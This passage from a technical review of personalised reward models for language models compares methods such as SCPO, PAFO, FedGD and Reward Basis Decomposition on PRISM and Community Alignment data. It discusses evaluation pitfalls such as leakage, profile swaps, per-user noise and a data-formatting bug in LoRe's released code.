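W = min(exp((r_g(x, y⁺) − r_g(x, y⁻)) / β), 1)

The constant β sets how quickly the weight falls as the disagreement grows. Finally, SCPO fine-tunes a copy r of the general model with the usual loss, multiplied by the weight:

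−W · log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

With β = 1, the weight on a disagreeing pair equals p/(1 − p). A near tie with p = 0.45 gets a weight of 0.82, while p = 0.2 gets 0.25 and p = 0.05 gets 0.05. (One sentence in the paper describes strong disagreement as a high p, but in the formula it corresponds to a low p.) In a real example, a Canadian asked whether Nietzsche was wrong and preferred the answer that declined to judge. The general model scored that answer −0.89 and the other 0.51, so the weight is exp(−1.4), or about 0.25.

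At the start, ordinary fine-tuning changes the gap on a pair in proportion to 1 − p, so the gap changes most where the general model is most wrong. Multiplying by p/(1 − p) makes the change proportional to p instead. For a pair with p = 0.05, this factor falls from 0.95 to 0.05, so training concentrates on pairs the general model scores nearly equally.

### Results in seven countries

Oh and colleagues trained models for Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. Between 47 and 91 PRISM participants were born in each of these countries. They left out the United States and Britain because they took those countries to represent majority opinion. They split the data by user, so no test user appears in the training data.

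The table gives average pairwise accuracy in per cent, starting from OpenAssistant's small reward model. In "dissenting" pairs, about 41% of the test set, the general model disagrees with the group member. The last column can be calculated from the other two and the size of each part of the test set.

| Training | All pairs | Dissenting pairs | Other pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (general model) | 58.6 | 0 | 100 |
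| Ordinary fine-tuning | 62.1 | 27.4 | 87 |
| Filter only | 46.9 | 63.0 | 36 |
| Weights only | 61.1 | 18.2 | 91 |
| SCPO, untuned | 62.7 | 40.6 | 78 |
| SCPO, tuned | 63.4 | 28.7 | 88 |

Training only on disagreements brought accuracy down to 46.9%, which is worse than guessing. The general model gets every pair in that training set wrong, so the easiest way to fit them all is to reverse its scores. The resulting model is right on 63% of the dissenting pairs but wrong on nearly two thirds of the others, including those where nearly everyone prefers a coherent answer to a garbled one. Chileans agree with the general model more often than not, but the training set includes none of that agreement. The weights limit the damage by reducing the influence of the pairs that push most strongly towards reversal. The tuned version also raises τ to 0.7, which brings back some pairs where the general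 model mildly agrees with the Chilean preference, so it trains on 58% of the data.

Tuned SCPO beats ordinary fine-tuning by 1.3 points on average. South Africa, Mexico, Israel and Canada gained about 2 to 2.5 points each, and the other three countries hardly changed. The paper's headline gain of up to 7 points comes from the untuned version in Mexico, where it scored 67.7% against 60.9%. Mexico's results in the tuning experiments are all multiples of 1/122, which implies a test set of 122 pairs from roughly ten people, so the headline gain would be about eight pairs.

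Even the 1.3 points may be a slight overestimate, because Oh and colleagues describe a training set and a test set but no tuning set, and they chose the values of τ and β that gave the best test results. As a control, they kept the same number of pairs at random. This scored 60.3%, compared with 63.7% for SCPO's selection in the same experiment, so the smaller dataset alone doesn't explain the gain.

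It is less clear how much these gains have to do with nationality. None of the comparisons trains a model on one country and tests it on another, so the 3.6 points from ordinary fine-tuning could come partly from training on PRISM's short answers and controversial topics. With the larger and newer Tülu 3 reward model, there was little to gain. The general model scored 62.6%, ordinary fine-tuning 62.9%, the weights alone 63.0% and tuned SCPO 61.8%.

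The results on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international survey questions, look much better. The reward model scores each answer option, and the test measures how closely these scores match the percentages of people in the country who chose each option, with 100 being a perfect match.

| Country | General model | GPO | SCPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chile | 83.0 | 83.2 | 92.6 |
| Australia | 82.1 | 82.8 | 81.8 |
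| Mexico | 84.0 | 83.4 | 92.5 |
| Canada | 82.9 | 83.7 | 91.9 |
| Average | 83.0 | 83.3 | 89.7 |

Gains of 9 points in three countries are unlikely to be noise. But Oh and colleagues dropped New Zealand and Israel because SCPO had done worse than ordinary fine-tuning there on PRISM, and the dataset has no South African answers. They also don't report how an ordinary fine-tuned model does on this test, so the gain may not be specific to SCPO. The measure depends on the gaps between scores as well as their order, so fine-tuning could improve it just by making an overconfident model's scores less extreme.

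### Is strong dissent a mistake?

Oh and colleagues justify the weights by arguing that a group's preference reflects a subtle but real cultural difference when the general model scores the two answers almost equally, but is more likely to be an error when it contradicts a large gap in the scores. Some of their extreme cases support this. In one, a participant's preferred answer to a question about slicing a cheesecake ended in a stray block of computer code. They also see the weights as a safeguard against entrenching biased or harmful content in the name of representation.

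The strength of the argument from error depends on how unusual the group is. Suppose the general model is confident on 100 pairs and people click the wrong answer 10% of the time. If the group truly disagrees with the model on 5 of the pairs, about 14 labels will contradict the model, and two thirds of those will be mistakes. If it truly disagrees on 30, about 34 labels will contradict the model, and four fifths of those will be genuine. A weight for these labels that is sensible in one case is therefore badly wrong in the other, and nobody knows in advance which case applies.

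One objection to SCPO is that it gives little weight to the preferences that most distinguish a group. Suppose a devout community consistently prefers religious answers about grief, and the general model gives those choices a probability of 5%. At β = 1, twenty such pairs count for about as much as one near tie. The worry is realistic because all six models in EVALUESTEER favoured answers in which God is unimportant. Elle also found that reward models can systematically reward harmful stereotypes, so they are a doubtful standard for judging which opinions are excessive. Although Oh and colleagues say they do not assume that the general model is correct, multiplying a pair's loss by 0.05 has much the same effect.

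The size of a disagreement is also a poor guide to harm. In another of the extreme cases, the model called "the National party" a party for white middle-aged people, which the paper lists as an unwarranted opinion. But the participant had asked the model what it disliked about the party and may have wanted a frank reply. Developers worried about harmful content would do better to screen for it directly.

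The results in the table partly support both sides. On its own, the weighting lowered accuracy on dissenting pairs from 27.4% to 18.2%, as the critics would expect, and overall accuracy by a point. For New Zealand, a very gentle weighting (β = 4) worked best, and Oh and colleagues suggest that stronger weights may have removed useful information. But the full untuned method, which combines the filter and the weights, was right on 40.6% of dissenting pairs, well above ordinary fine-tuning. The weights seem to help mainly by repairing the harm that the filter does. That is a reason to use them with the filter, but it is little evidence about whether strong dissent is usually a mistake.

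Having several members of a group judge the same pair could settle this for that group, because members will repeat a judgement that reflects a shared conviction but rarely one person's mistake. Community Alignment already has judgements from at least ten people on some of its prompts, so the experiment is feasible for the five countries it covers.

### Group labels and stereotypes

A reward model for Mexico is still shared, but by fewer people. In one cluster of PRISM prompts, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked near-identical questions about whether God exists. On such questions, a country's model will reward the answers that the national majority prefers, so a Mexican atheist may be worse off with a Mexican reward model than with a general one. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that national averages can hide internal minorities and encourage essentialist ideas of culture.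 They also used only English data, which is an odd basis for modelling Chile or Mexico, where most people speak Spanish.

Demographic groups may be even less informative than countries. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, with the kind of output layer that reward models use, to predict how 2,614 annotators had rated texts for qualities such as politeness and offensiveness. Adding age, gender, race and education to the input improved predictions for annotators the model had seen in training, but adding an arbitrary ID number improved them much more. Using the attributes together with the ID was almost no better than using the ID alone. For new annotators, the attributes gave a negligible gain. The improvement for annotators seen in training had come mainly from people whose combination of attributes was unique and so identified them individually.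 This fits the finding by Sorensen and colleagues that written value profiles mostly carry more information than demographics.

The evidence is mixed. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) found that rich combinations of traits help substantially to explain how annotators differ, whereas earlier work on one trait at a time had found no such effect. But Orlikowski and colleagues had already combined four traits, so the number of traits can't fully explain the difference in results. Because their four traits did not include nationality or religion, their result is weaker evidence against national models than against models for women or for graduates.

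Developers can group people by how they choose, without using labels, but this does not guarantee better predictions. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) split 21 annotators into two clusters this way and trained a reward model for each. The two models scored 53.2% and 52.7%, compared with 52.1% for a shared model. All three scores are close to chance.

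### PAFO: group specialists as teachers

Pareto Fairness Optimization (*PAFO*) uses groups only during training. Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind GPO, developed it after observing that personalised reward models predict common tastes much better than rare ones. The loss is an average over all pairs, so common tastes dominate it even when the model knows who the user is. PAFO aims for a Pareto improvement, in which at least one group gains and no group loses.

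Training has three steps. PAFO first trains a personalised reward model on everyone's data, with a learned vector for each user and some of the user's past choices in the input. This model serves the majority well. PAFO then continues training copies of it on minority data alone, which produces minority specialists. Finally, it trains a single model, the student, to imitate whichever specialist belongs to the user's group. If that specialist gives the chosen answer an 80% probability, the student's target for the pair is 80%. The full loss is

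α × (ordinary preference loss) + (1 − α) × (imitation loss)

where α, between 0 and 1, balances the two. The group label only decides which specialist acts as teacher, so the finished student does not need it.

Zhao, Ni and colleagues tested PAFO on two sets of simulated users. Their version of PersonalLLM has 100 users, and the minority is the 15 whom the others agree with least. In the other dataset, DSP, each user likes one style of answer. The majority like academic or business answers, and each of three rarer styles has 5% of the users. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

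| Reward model | PersonalLLM, minority | PersonalLLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared | 56.7 | 87.9 | 31.5 | 78.8 |
| VPL | 50.3 | 86.7 | 30.9 | 77.2 |
| GPO | 34.0 | 88.8 | 33.7 | 78.2 |
| Personalised model from step one | 70.3 | 89.3 | 69.7 | 78.4 |
| Same, with extra weight on minority pairs | 73.3 | 90.1 | 72.7 | 76.4 |
| Minority specialist | 86.7 | 74.5 | 82.7 | 49.4 |
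| PAFO | 75.0 | 91.1 | 74.5 | 78.7 |

PAFO improves on its own starting model for all four sets of users. The margins are modest. For the PersonalLLM minority, PAFO leads simple reweighting by only five of the 300 test pairs. VPL and GPO did worse than a shared model for that minority, so personalisation does not automatically help the people a shared model serves badly.

The minority specialist beats PAFO by 8 to 12 points for the people it was built for but performs badly for everyone else. Separate models are therefore the better choice when a developer reliably knows who belongs to which group, but they are risky when the developer has to guess. Real minorities may also be harder to serve than these, whose preferences are always consistent. Zhao, Ni and colleagues report no results for unseen users, who would not yet have a learned vector.

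### One balanced model as a starting point

Federated learning keeps preference data on users' devices. A server sends out a model, each device trains it briefly on local data, and the server averages the results. Federated systems often keep one model per group of similar users, on the theory that averaging models trained by people who disagree makes the result worse for all of them. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), who are not the team behind VALUEFLOW, tested that theory in *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*.

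A simulation divided 40 users equally into four groups, by whether they wanted elementary or PhD-level answers and whether they wanted humorous or serious ones. Separate reward models for the four true groups started at 92.2% accuracy and fell to 91.5% after ten steps of fine-tuning on each user's own choices. A single averaged model started at 50.4%, about the same as guessing, and reached 93.5% after the same fine-tuning.

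Their explanation is that all users need a model that can detect humour, and they disagree only about whether humour is good. Averaging preserves the ability to detect humour but cancels out the opposing preferences. On the pairs it got wrong, the averaged model scored the rejected answer only 2.3 points higher on average, compared with 12.4 for the group models. Ten steps corrected 92% of the averaged model's errors but only 26% of the group models' errors.

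The cancellation fails when groups differ in size. With groups of 15, 15, 5 and 5 users, the averaged model reproduced the majority's verdicts and was still at 61.8% after ten steps. Drawing users equally from the four groups during training raised this to 92.4%. FedGD, the method Kim and colleagues propose, does this without group labels. It trains several temporary models, assigns each user to the one that best predicts their choices, then discards them and trains a single model on a balanced sample. Training the ordinary averaged model for twice as long also brought it to 90.6%, so balancing mainly saves training time.

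On 34 real annotators of Reddit summaries, FedGD reached 64.4% after 240 steps and ordinary averaging reached 63.0%, a difference within the margin of error. A system with one model per discovered group reached 57.1%, which is direct evidence against separate models when the groups are uncertain. But these annotators had supplied about 4,250 comparisons each, and few chatbot users will ever supply nearly that many. Someone with five or ten recorded choices provides much less data for fine-tuning, so the original argument for borrowing from a group still applies to them.

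## Whether accuracy gains come from the individual or from shared preferences

Fine-tuning a reward model on the choices of PRISM participants makes it better at predicting their choices, with or without information about who is choosing. According to the sceptical view, this explains almost all of the improvement that personalised reward models show on real data. A general reward model was trained on other people's judgements of other language models' answers, so fine-tuning can teach it a lot about a new population, such as how much hedging its members tolerate. Once a shared model has learned these preferences, adding a profile may improve its predictions only slightly.

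The prompt also reveals a good deal about the user who wrote it. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Leqi and colleagues, 2026) notes that users with different preferences tend to ask different things, so a model trained on pooled choices can learn which answers suit which kinds of prompt. Someone who asks for a psalm to read at a funeral probably wants a religious answer, and a shared model can learn this from everyone's data. That leaves personalisation to explain the disagreement between people who ask the same thing, and part of that disagreement comes from inconsistency in people's own choices, which no profile can predict.

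The sceptics' best-known evidence comes from Ryan and colleagues, whose personas never improved a fine-tuned shared model by more than the margin of error.

### Which difference measures personalisation

Researchers could tell whether the sceptics are right by comparing five scores on the same test pairs: those of the untuned reward model, a shared model fine-tuned on the personalised model's training data, the personalised model with another user's profile, the personalised model with the right profile, and the oracle.

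| Difference | What it measures |
| --- | --- |
| Shared model minus untuned model | What training taught about the population |
| Right profile minus shared model | What knowing the individual adds |
| Right profile minus another user's profile | How strongly the model reacts to the profile |
| Oracle minus right profile | What a better profile, or better use of it, could still add |

The gain from personalisation is the personalised model's score with the right profile minus the shared model's score. Both models need the same base model, training data and amount of training, or the gap will include those differences too. Comparing a personalised model with an untuned one would count everything the model had learned about the population as a gain from personalisation.

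Swapping in another user's profile overstates the gain from personalisation, even though it keeps the model the same. Suppose 60% of users prefer answer A on some prompt, so that a perfect personalised model is 40 points more accurate than a shared one. If that model gets a randomly drawn user's profile instead, it is right only when the two users agree, which happens 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. The swap therefore lowers accuracy by 48 points, more than the 40 that personalisation gained. If 80% prefer A, the swap lowers accuracy by 32 points, while the gain is 20. With a majority share p, the swap overstates the gain by a factor of 2p, which grows as users agree more.

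Real histories add a further problem, because another user's history is usually about other topics. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) measured this on a different task, sorting news articles into 15 categories with six of the user's earlier articles as the history. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three training runs.

| What the model received | Accuracy |
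| --- | --- |
| The user's own history | 79.4 |
| Other users' articles, matched by category and wording | 78.4 |
| No history, in a model trained without any | 77.1 |
| A similar user's history | 75.8 |
| No history, in the model trained with histories | 74.5 |
| A random user's history | 69.2 |

The random swap suggests that the user's own history is worth 10 points, but compared with a model trained without one, it is worth only 2.3. Most of the 10 points comes from the harm done by an irrelevant history, and the category labels of the six articles, without any text, reproduced 86% of the gap. Blanking out the history at test time also exaggerates its value, at 4.8 points, because the model has learned to depend on it. *Less Is Personal* (2026) takes a similar approach to swaps, from records matched for content to whole profiles, and treats the resulting differences as effects of replacing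 a record, not of who the user is.

The same pattern appears in reward modelling. When Zhang and colleagues tested P-GenRM on PRISM, its accuracy was 65.3% with the user's own choices and 57.7% with only similar users' choices. The gap is nearly 8 points, but P-GenRM's lead over a shared model was only 2 points. The label-reversal test has a similar limit, since a model that responds to reversed labels is using the history but may not predict any better because of it.

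Another option is to give the personalised model the average user's profile, as VISTA's developers did with survey answers. This avoids misleading the model with a stranger's preferences and keeps its architecture the same.

Real people have no oracle, but their consistency gives a rough idea of the ceiling on accuracy. In PRISM-X, participants talked to four models, rated each conversation from 0 to 100 and also ranked the four models. Kirk and colleagues found a Kendall correlation of 0.57 between the ratings and the rankings, which means the two agreed on about 78% of pairs if there were no ties. The top-rated model was also ranked first in 69% of cases. Participants were judging whole conversations, and made both judgements within minutes of each other, so these figures do not apply exactly to single answers. Still, a reward model with 65% accuracy is probably closer to its ceiling than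 it looks.

### Known users, new users and leaks between turns

A model can use a profile to identify a user from its training data and retrieve that person's choices. Romanova and colleagues trained on half of their users and tested on both halves. For users in the training half, accuracy was 3.2 points higher with the user's own history than with a similar user's. For the other half, the difference was only 0.65 points, with a 95% interval from −1.1 to 2.2.

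Romanova and colleagues also trained a model after permanently replacing each user's history with that of one similar user. It scored 78.9%, almost the same as the 79.4% with the right histories. Because each user always had the same substitute history, the model could have been using it to recognise the user, though they note that it could also have learned something useful from the content of the articles.

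Accuracy gains on known users are useful because most of a chatbot's users come back. But they are weak evidence that the model can predict preferences from a value profile, which it needs to do for someone who has just filled in a values survey.

PRISM's format creates another way for information to leak from the training set into the test set. In the opening turn of each conversation, participants rated up to four answers from different language models. Four ratings yield six preference pairs, and a random split may put five of these in the training set and one in the test set. If the training set includes the pairs in which A beat B and B beat C, the reward model can use them to predict that A beat C.

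Training on later turns also leaks the answers to earlier ones if the model's input includes the transcript, because the transcript at turn two contains the reply that won turn one. Keeping each conversation in one set prevents both problems. A personalised method also needs a history from other conversations, because earlier turns of the same conversation reveal its topic and the kind of answer the user wants at that moment. Zhang and colleagues define P-GenRM's history as a random selection of the user's earlier turns, which could include turns from the same conversation.

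### Why PRISM accuracies from different papers are not comparable

Researchers have turned PRISM's ratings into test pairs in several ways. Bose and colleagues dropped participants with fewer than six conversations and split the rest into 643 known and 643 unseen users. Ryan and colleagues took every possible pair of responses from each turn and dropped pairs whose ratings were within 10 points of each other. They then applied the same filters as on Chatbot Arena, which remove pairs on which language-model judges agree. Dropping near-ties makes a test easier, because people are less consistent about them, while dropping pairs on which the judges agree makes it harder.

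The mix of turns also affects accuracy. Opening pairs compare responses from different language models, so a shared reward model can do well by recognising the better model. Later pairs compare two samples from the same model, which are often nearly interchangeable.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. The figures for LoRe and VRF (a newer low-rank method) are averages across known and unseen users, and the other two rows are for 8-billion-parameter models.

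| Source | Shared model | Personalised model | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bose and colleagues, LoRe | 62.5 | 71.0 | +8.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues, P-GenRM | 63.3 | 65.3 | +2.0 |
| *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, VRF | 60.1 | 61.8 | +1.7 |
| Ryan and colleagues, personas | 64.3 | 63.1 | −1.2 |

Ryan and colleagues' shared model scores higher than VRF, but the two were tested on different pairs and started from different base models, so the higher score doesn't show that it is the better model. The base model alone can change the score considerably. In *EXACT* (2026), reward models with a separate set of adapter weights for each PRISM user scored 54.8%, 58.9% and 49.6% on three base models, a range of 9 points, which is larger than any difference in the table. The differences in the table are more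 comparable than the raw scores, but they still depend on how many divisive pairs each test kept.

### The noise in one user's score

A measured accuracy a on n independent pairs has a standard error of √(a(1 − a)/n). Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tested on 15,754 PRISM pairs from 1,029 participants, with a median of 15 pairs each. At 65% accuracy, the standard error for a participant with 15 pairs is

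√(0.65 × 0.35 / 15) = 0.123

or about 12 points. The 95% interval then runs from roughly 41% to 89%, so the test cannot show whether personalisation helped that person by 2 points, or even by 10. Pooling all 15,754 pairs would reduce the standard error to 0.4 points.

When two models judge the same n pairs, only the pairs on which their predictions differ affect the comparison. If they differ on a share q of the pairs, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about √(q/n). With q = 10%, the standard error is 8 percentage points for one participant and 0.25 points for the whole test set.

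These formulas treat every pair as independent. But one person's pairs share topics and tastes, so a model tends to get them right or wrong together. A standard correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of pairs per user and ρ is the correlation between results on the same user's pairs. With 15 pairs per user and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 1.7, so 15,754 pairs carry as much information as about 9,300 independent ones. A simpler solution is to resample whole users when computing the interval, as Romanova and colleagues did.

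Noise can also make it look as if personalisation helps a few people enormously. In Romanova and colleagues' data, which had about five test articles per user, a tenth of the users accounted for 51% of the total effect of a random swap. But the effect looked almost equally concentrated when they simulated a population in which it was the same for everybody. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every user has the same measured effect, was 0.758 in the simulation and 0.761 in the real data. The measured effects were spread slightly more widely between users in the real data than in the simulation, so some of the variation may be real.

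### Reward Basis Decomposition

In November 2026, Eldagla and colleagues published the most direct test of the sceptical view so far. Their method, Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD), starts from the low-rank formula that LoRe uses and splits each user's weights in two:

w_u = w̄ + δ_u

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y) · V · (w̄ + δ_u)

All users share the weights w̄, and δ_u is the difference between user u's weights and w̄. The embedding e(x, y) and the matrix V have the same roles as in LoRe. The weights can be negative, so one user can penalise what another rewards.

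Suppose answer A scores 1.0 higher than B on the first basis reward and 0.8 lower on the second, and the shared weights are (0.5, 0.3). The shared weights then favour A by 0.5 − 0.24 = 0.26. For a user whose individual adjustment to the weights is δ = (0.2, −0.4), A's lead grows by 0.52 to 0.78, so the model still predicts A. For a user with δ = (−0.4, 0.2), it falls by 0.56 to −0.30, so the model predicts B. Setting every δ to zero after training gives both users the shared prediction, and the resulting change in accuracy measures how much the individual adjustments contribute.

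RBD learns V, w̄ and all the δ_u together, with the usual preference loss and two penalties:

λ_pop ‖Vw̄‖² + λ_δ × (average of ‖Vδ_u‖² over users)

The penalties discourage large rewards that come only from memorising the training pairs. Because the penalties are separate, a developer can restrain the individual parts without weakening the shared one. Eldagla and colleagues used validation data to choose the strength of each penalty.

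The main test used 200 Community Alignment users who had at least 50 usable pairs in English. The median user had 225 pairs, many more than in PRISM. The embeddings came from a frozen Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters, and the test set was a held-out fifth of the conversation turns. The untuned Skywork model scored 64.0%, and RBD scored 3.0 points higher. The individual parts changed accuracy by −0.07 ± 0.19 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero, so the whole gain came from the shared part.

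Eldagla and colleagues found no benefit from the individual parts at any of the nine penalty strengths they tried, including no penalty at all. This suggests that the lack of benefit wasn't caused by the penalty shrinking those parts too much. They also found no benefit among the 141 users with at least 200 pairs, or the 37 with at least 250.

To test the model on unseen users, they then trained it on 140 people, froze the shared part, and fitted only δ_u for each of the other 60. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The untuned model scored 63.8% on these 60 users.

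| Choices from each new user | Shared part only | With individual part | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 66.6 | 65.4 | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6 | 65.5 | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6 | 66.3 | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6 | 66.1 | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

The shared part was nearly 3 points more accurate than the untuned model for people who weren't in the training data. Learning about each person never improved on that, and when there were few choices to learn from, it seems to have fitted noise.

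Another experiment shows how similar these users' preferences are. Eldagla and colleagues split 941 Community Alignment users into two halves and trained a separate model on each. The shared part of one half's model predicted the other half's choices with 67.0% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the shared part of the other half's own model.

However, the preferences did not transfer to a different dataset. The shared part that RBD learned from PRISM scored 59.8% on Community Alignment, below the untuned model's 63.6% on the same split. The learned preferences may therefore reflect the kinds of answers in each dataset as much as the people who judged them.

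### LoRe's replication and the formatting bug

Eldagla and colleagues trained LoRe on the same 200 users. It reached 99.5% accuracy on the training pairs but only 61% on the test pairs, about 3 points below the untuned model. RBD reached 72.5% in training and 67% in testing. With a single basis reward, which leaves little room for memorising, LoRe almost matched the untuned model. RBD's 6-point lead over LoRe comes from better control of overfitting, though without the paper's other comparisons it could be mistaken for progress in personalisation.

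These scores are far from LoRe's published results, in which it beat a shared model by 8.5 points on PRISM. Eldagla and colleagues found a bug in the released data preparation code, which stored each chosen answer as plain text but each rejected answer as a list. Rejected answers therefore reached the reward model inside brackets and quotation marks, and a model could score almost perfectly on both the training and test sets by preferring answers without brackets. After they fixed the bug, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, the same as the untuned model's.

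They also found that the code had loaded the wrong part of the Skywork model as its scoring layer, so the penalty meant to keep LoRe close to the original reward model pulled it towards an arbitrary target instead.

According to Eldagla and colleagues, LoRe's developers indicated in private correspondence that the formatting bug had affected their published accuracies. It's not clear exactly how, because the published PRISM score was 71%, not 98%, and the shared model in the same experiment scored only 62.5%, though it could presumably have exploited the brackets too. Still, the 71% no longer counts as evidence for personalisation. LoRe also showed no advantage on PRISM in the VRF experiments, which used a different base model, scoring 60.0% against 60.1% for a shared model.

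### Can the method detect individual preferences?

To check that their null result did not simply reflect a method unable to detect individual preferences, Eldagla and colleagues created 60 simulated users with likes and dislikes along ten dimensions, all judging the same pool of 1,200 answers. At least two users made opposite choices on 37% of the distinct pairs. In one run, the untuned model scored 48.0%, a single direction fitted to everyone 52.2%, each user's own direction 91.1% and the oracle 100%. Averaged over four runs, a user's own direction scored 40 points higher than another user's, whereas that advantage was approximately zero for the real users in both datasets.

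They also added an artificial preference to PRISM. Using the embeddings of real answer pairs, they removed any existing preference along one direction and added one that pointed one way for half of the users and the opposite way for the rest. Accuracy was 54% without the artificial preference and 83% with it, using only 15 pairs per user. So 15 pairs per user are enough to reveal an individual preference of that strength.

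Neither test rules out individual preferences that RBD would miss. The weakest signal planted in PRISM was half the typical difference between two real answers, and it divided people into only two groups. Real preferences may be much weaker and vary along many dimensions. Even in the simulated population, RBD matched only about half of the users more closely to their own planted direction than to anyone else's.

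The frozen embeddings are another weakness. Skywork's developers trained it to predict one ranking for everybody, so training put little pressure on the model to keep features that please some people and annoy others. If its embeddings barely encode whether an answer is religious, no set of weights can recover a preference for religious answers. The planted preferences cannot test this, because Eldagla and colleagues defined them as directions within those same embeddings.

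They also guaranteed that a linear formula would work. RBD scores each answer as a weighted sum of its embedding's coordinates. Unlike PAL, it may therefore do badly with someone who wants a moderate amount of some quality. It may also do badly with someone who likes warmth in personal advice but not in technical answers.

Eldagla and colleagues also say that their result concerns only what RBD can recover from these data with this representation, and does not show that individual preferences are absent.

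### Positive results on real users

VRF trains all the weights of its 0.6-billion-parameter reward model, so it avoids the problem of frozen embeddings. It represents each user as a distribution over possible tastes, with a wider spread for users it knows less about. On unseen PRISM users it scored 61.6%, against 60.2% for a shared model. On real annotators of Reddit summaries, with 150 training pairs per known user, it scored 62.9% over both groups, against 60.9%.

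These gains are consistent with a small individual effect, but part of them may come from VRF's modified preference loss, which gives a pair less weight when the basis rewards disagree about it. With the ordinary loss, VRF's accuracy on PRISM fell to 58.2%, below the shared model's 60.1%. The new loss may help mainly by preventing overfitting. VRF's lead over PAL for unseen PRISM users was also largest when each user had supplied only one choice, which is odd if the lead comes from knowing the user well. The main experiments do not include a run of VRF with the average user's weights, which would show how much of the gain is personal.

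P-GenRM's 2-point lead over a shared model is similarly ambiguous, because its written reasoning may explain part of the gain. Profiles also do not help every reward model. In *Personalized RewardBench*, adding the profile generally improved VPL and GPO on a 3-billion-parameter base, but lowered an ordinary reward model's accuracy on lifestyle questions from 71.2% to 68.6%. Each subject area had roughly 800 to 1,100 test pairs, which gives a margin of error of about 3 points, so the 2.6-point drop could be chance.

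PRISM-X is the closest to this comparison with live human judgement, although it tested policies, not reward models. Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 PRISM participants two years later and had them talk to several models without knowing which was which. One had been fine-tuned on everyone's PRISM ratings (the pooled model), and another also had a learned vector for each participant (the personalised model). On a 100-point scale, participants rated the pooled model 4.3 points above the original and the personalised model 5.8 points above it. About three quarters of the personalised model's improvement therefore came from training on the pooled preferences. The difference between the two fine-tuned models was 1.46 points, which was small but statistically significant. When participants chose between single replies, they picked the personalised model in 31.8% of trials and the pooled model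 in 28.5%, a difference that just missed significance after correction for multiple tests.

The strongest evidence for an individual effect is VISTA's 6-point gain on the World Values Survey, which doesn't measure chat preferences. People clearly differ in their values, and a model can learn those differences from their answers. But the survey's questions are directly about values, while two chatbot answers also differ in accuracy, tone and detail, and most people may care more about those qualities.

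Present evidence suggests the sceptics are mostly right about PRISM and Community Alignment. Information about the individual could plausibly add 1 or 2 points of accuracy. The larger gains in the literature come from simulated users or, in LoRe's case, from results affected by a bug.

### Data that could settle the question

Collecting more choices per person will not on its own settle whether accuracy gains come from the individual or from shared preferences, since RBD found no individual effect even among users with 250 pairs. Researchers first need to know how much of the disagreement in the data is stable, which they could measure by showing people the same pairs again a few weeks later.

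Suppose 70% of people choose A and 30% choose B. If each person picks A with a probability of 70%, they will repeat their choice 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, and no profile could raise accuracy above the 70% that a shared model already achieves. If nearly everyone repeats their choice, the split reflects real differences between people, and a good profile could take accuracy much higher. PRISM-X found that 92% of participants agreed that what they had written two years earlier about how an AI should behave still applied, which hints that preferences last. But people may be less consistent in their choices than in their stated preferences.

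The repeated pairs should include answers that express opposing values, and many people should judge each pair. Collectors could start with the Community Alignment prompts that at least ten people have already judged. They would also need every participant to complete a proper values questionnaire, to test written profiles as well as profiles learned from choices.

The test would then compare a shared model with a personalised one given, in turn, the right profile, the average profile and a similar person's profile. To find out whether frozen embeddings hide individual preferences, researchers should train all the weights in one version and keep the embeddings frozen in another. If two models differ on 10% of predictions and each person supplies 50 test pairs with a correlation of 0.05, about 280 unseen users would give a standard error of half a point, just enough to distinguish a 1-point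 gain from zero.

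## Whether steerability on benchmarks carries over to training

A developer choosing a base for a personalised reward model could run several candidates through a benchmark such as EVALUESTEER and pick the one that follows profiles best. This assumes that a model's steerability by prompt predicts how well it will do after training, but nobody has tested that directly. No published study appears to fine-tune a reward model on EVALUESTEER, or on similar pairs in which values and style vary independently, and then test it on other data. Ghate and colleagues ran only prompting tests and left training to future work.

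The closest experiment is in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025), which fine-tunes a language model on 594 descriptions of Schwartz's ten original values, then checks for an effect on held-out survey questions and behavioural tests. But it trains the model that writes the answers rather than a reward model, which scores them.

Other studies offer indirect evidence on three questions: whether a model that is easy to steer by prompt gains more from training, whether training on synthetic pairs helps with real people, and whether a model trained on one personalised dataset does well on another. The answers could differ. For example, a reward model might learn from synthetic pairs to read profiles well but still predict real choices badly, because those choices depend on things outside the profile.

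### Easy to steer, easy to train?

To use a profile, a reward model has to recognise what an answer implies about a topic such as religion and connect that to the relevant line of the profile. A model that already does this when prompted has less to learn, so it should perform better after training. But a model may follow profiles in its prompt mainly because its developers trained it to follow instructions, which need not improve its understanding of values. If Sorensen is right that such training makes models worse at adapting to subjective judgements, the model that follows instructions best could even be a poor choice.

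Training can make a reward model steerable even when prompting alone does not. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, put labelled example pairs in the input of ordinary reward models and found no benefit. They then trained a model, ICRM, with such examples in its input. On RM-Bench, a general benchmark for reward models, its accuracy rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64.

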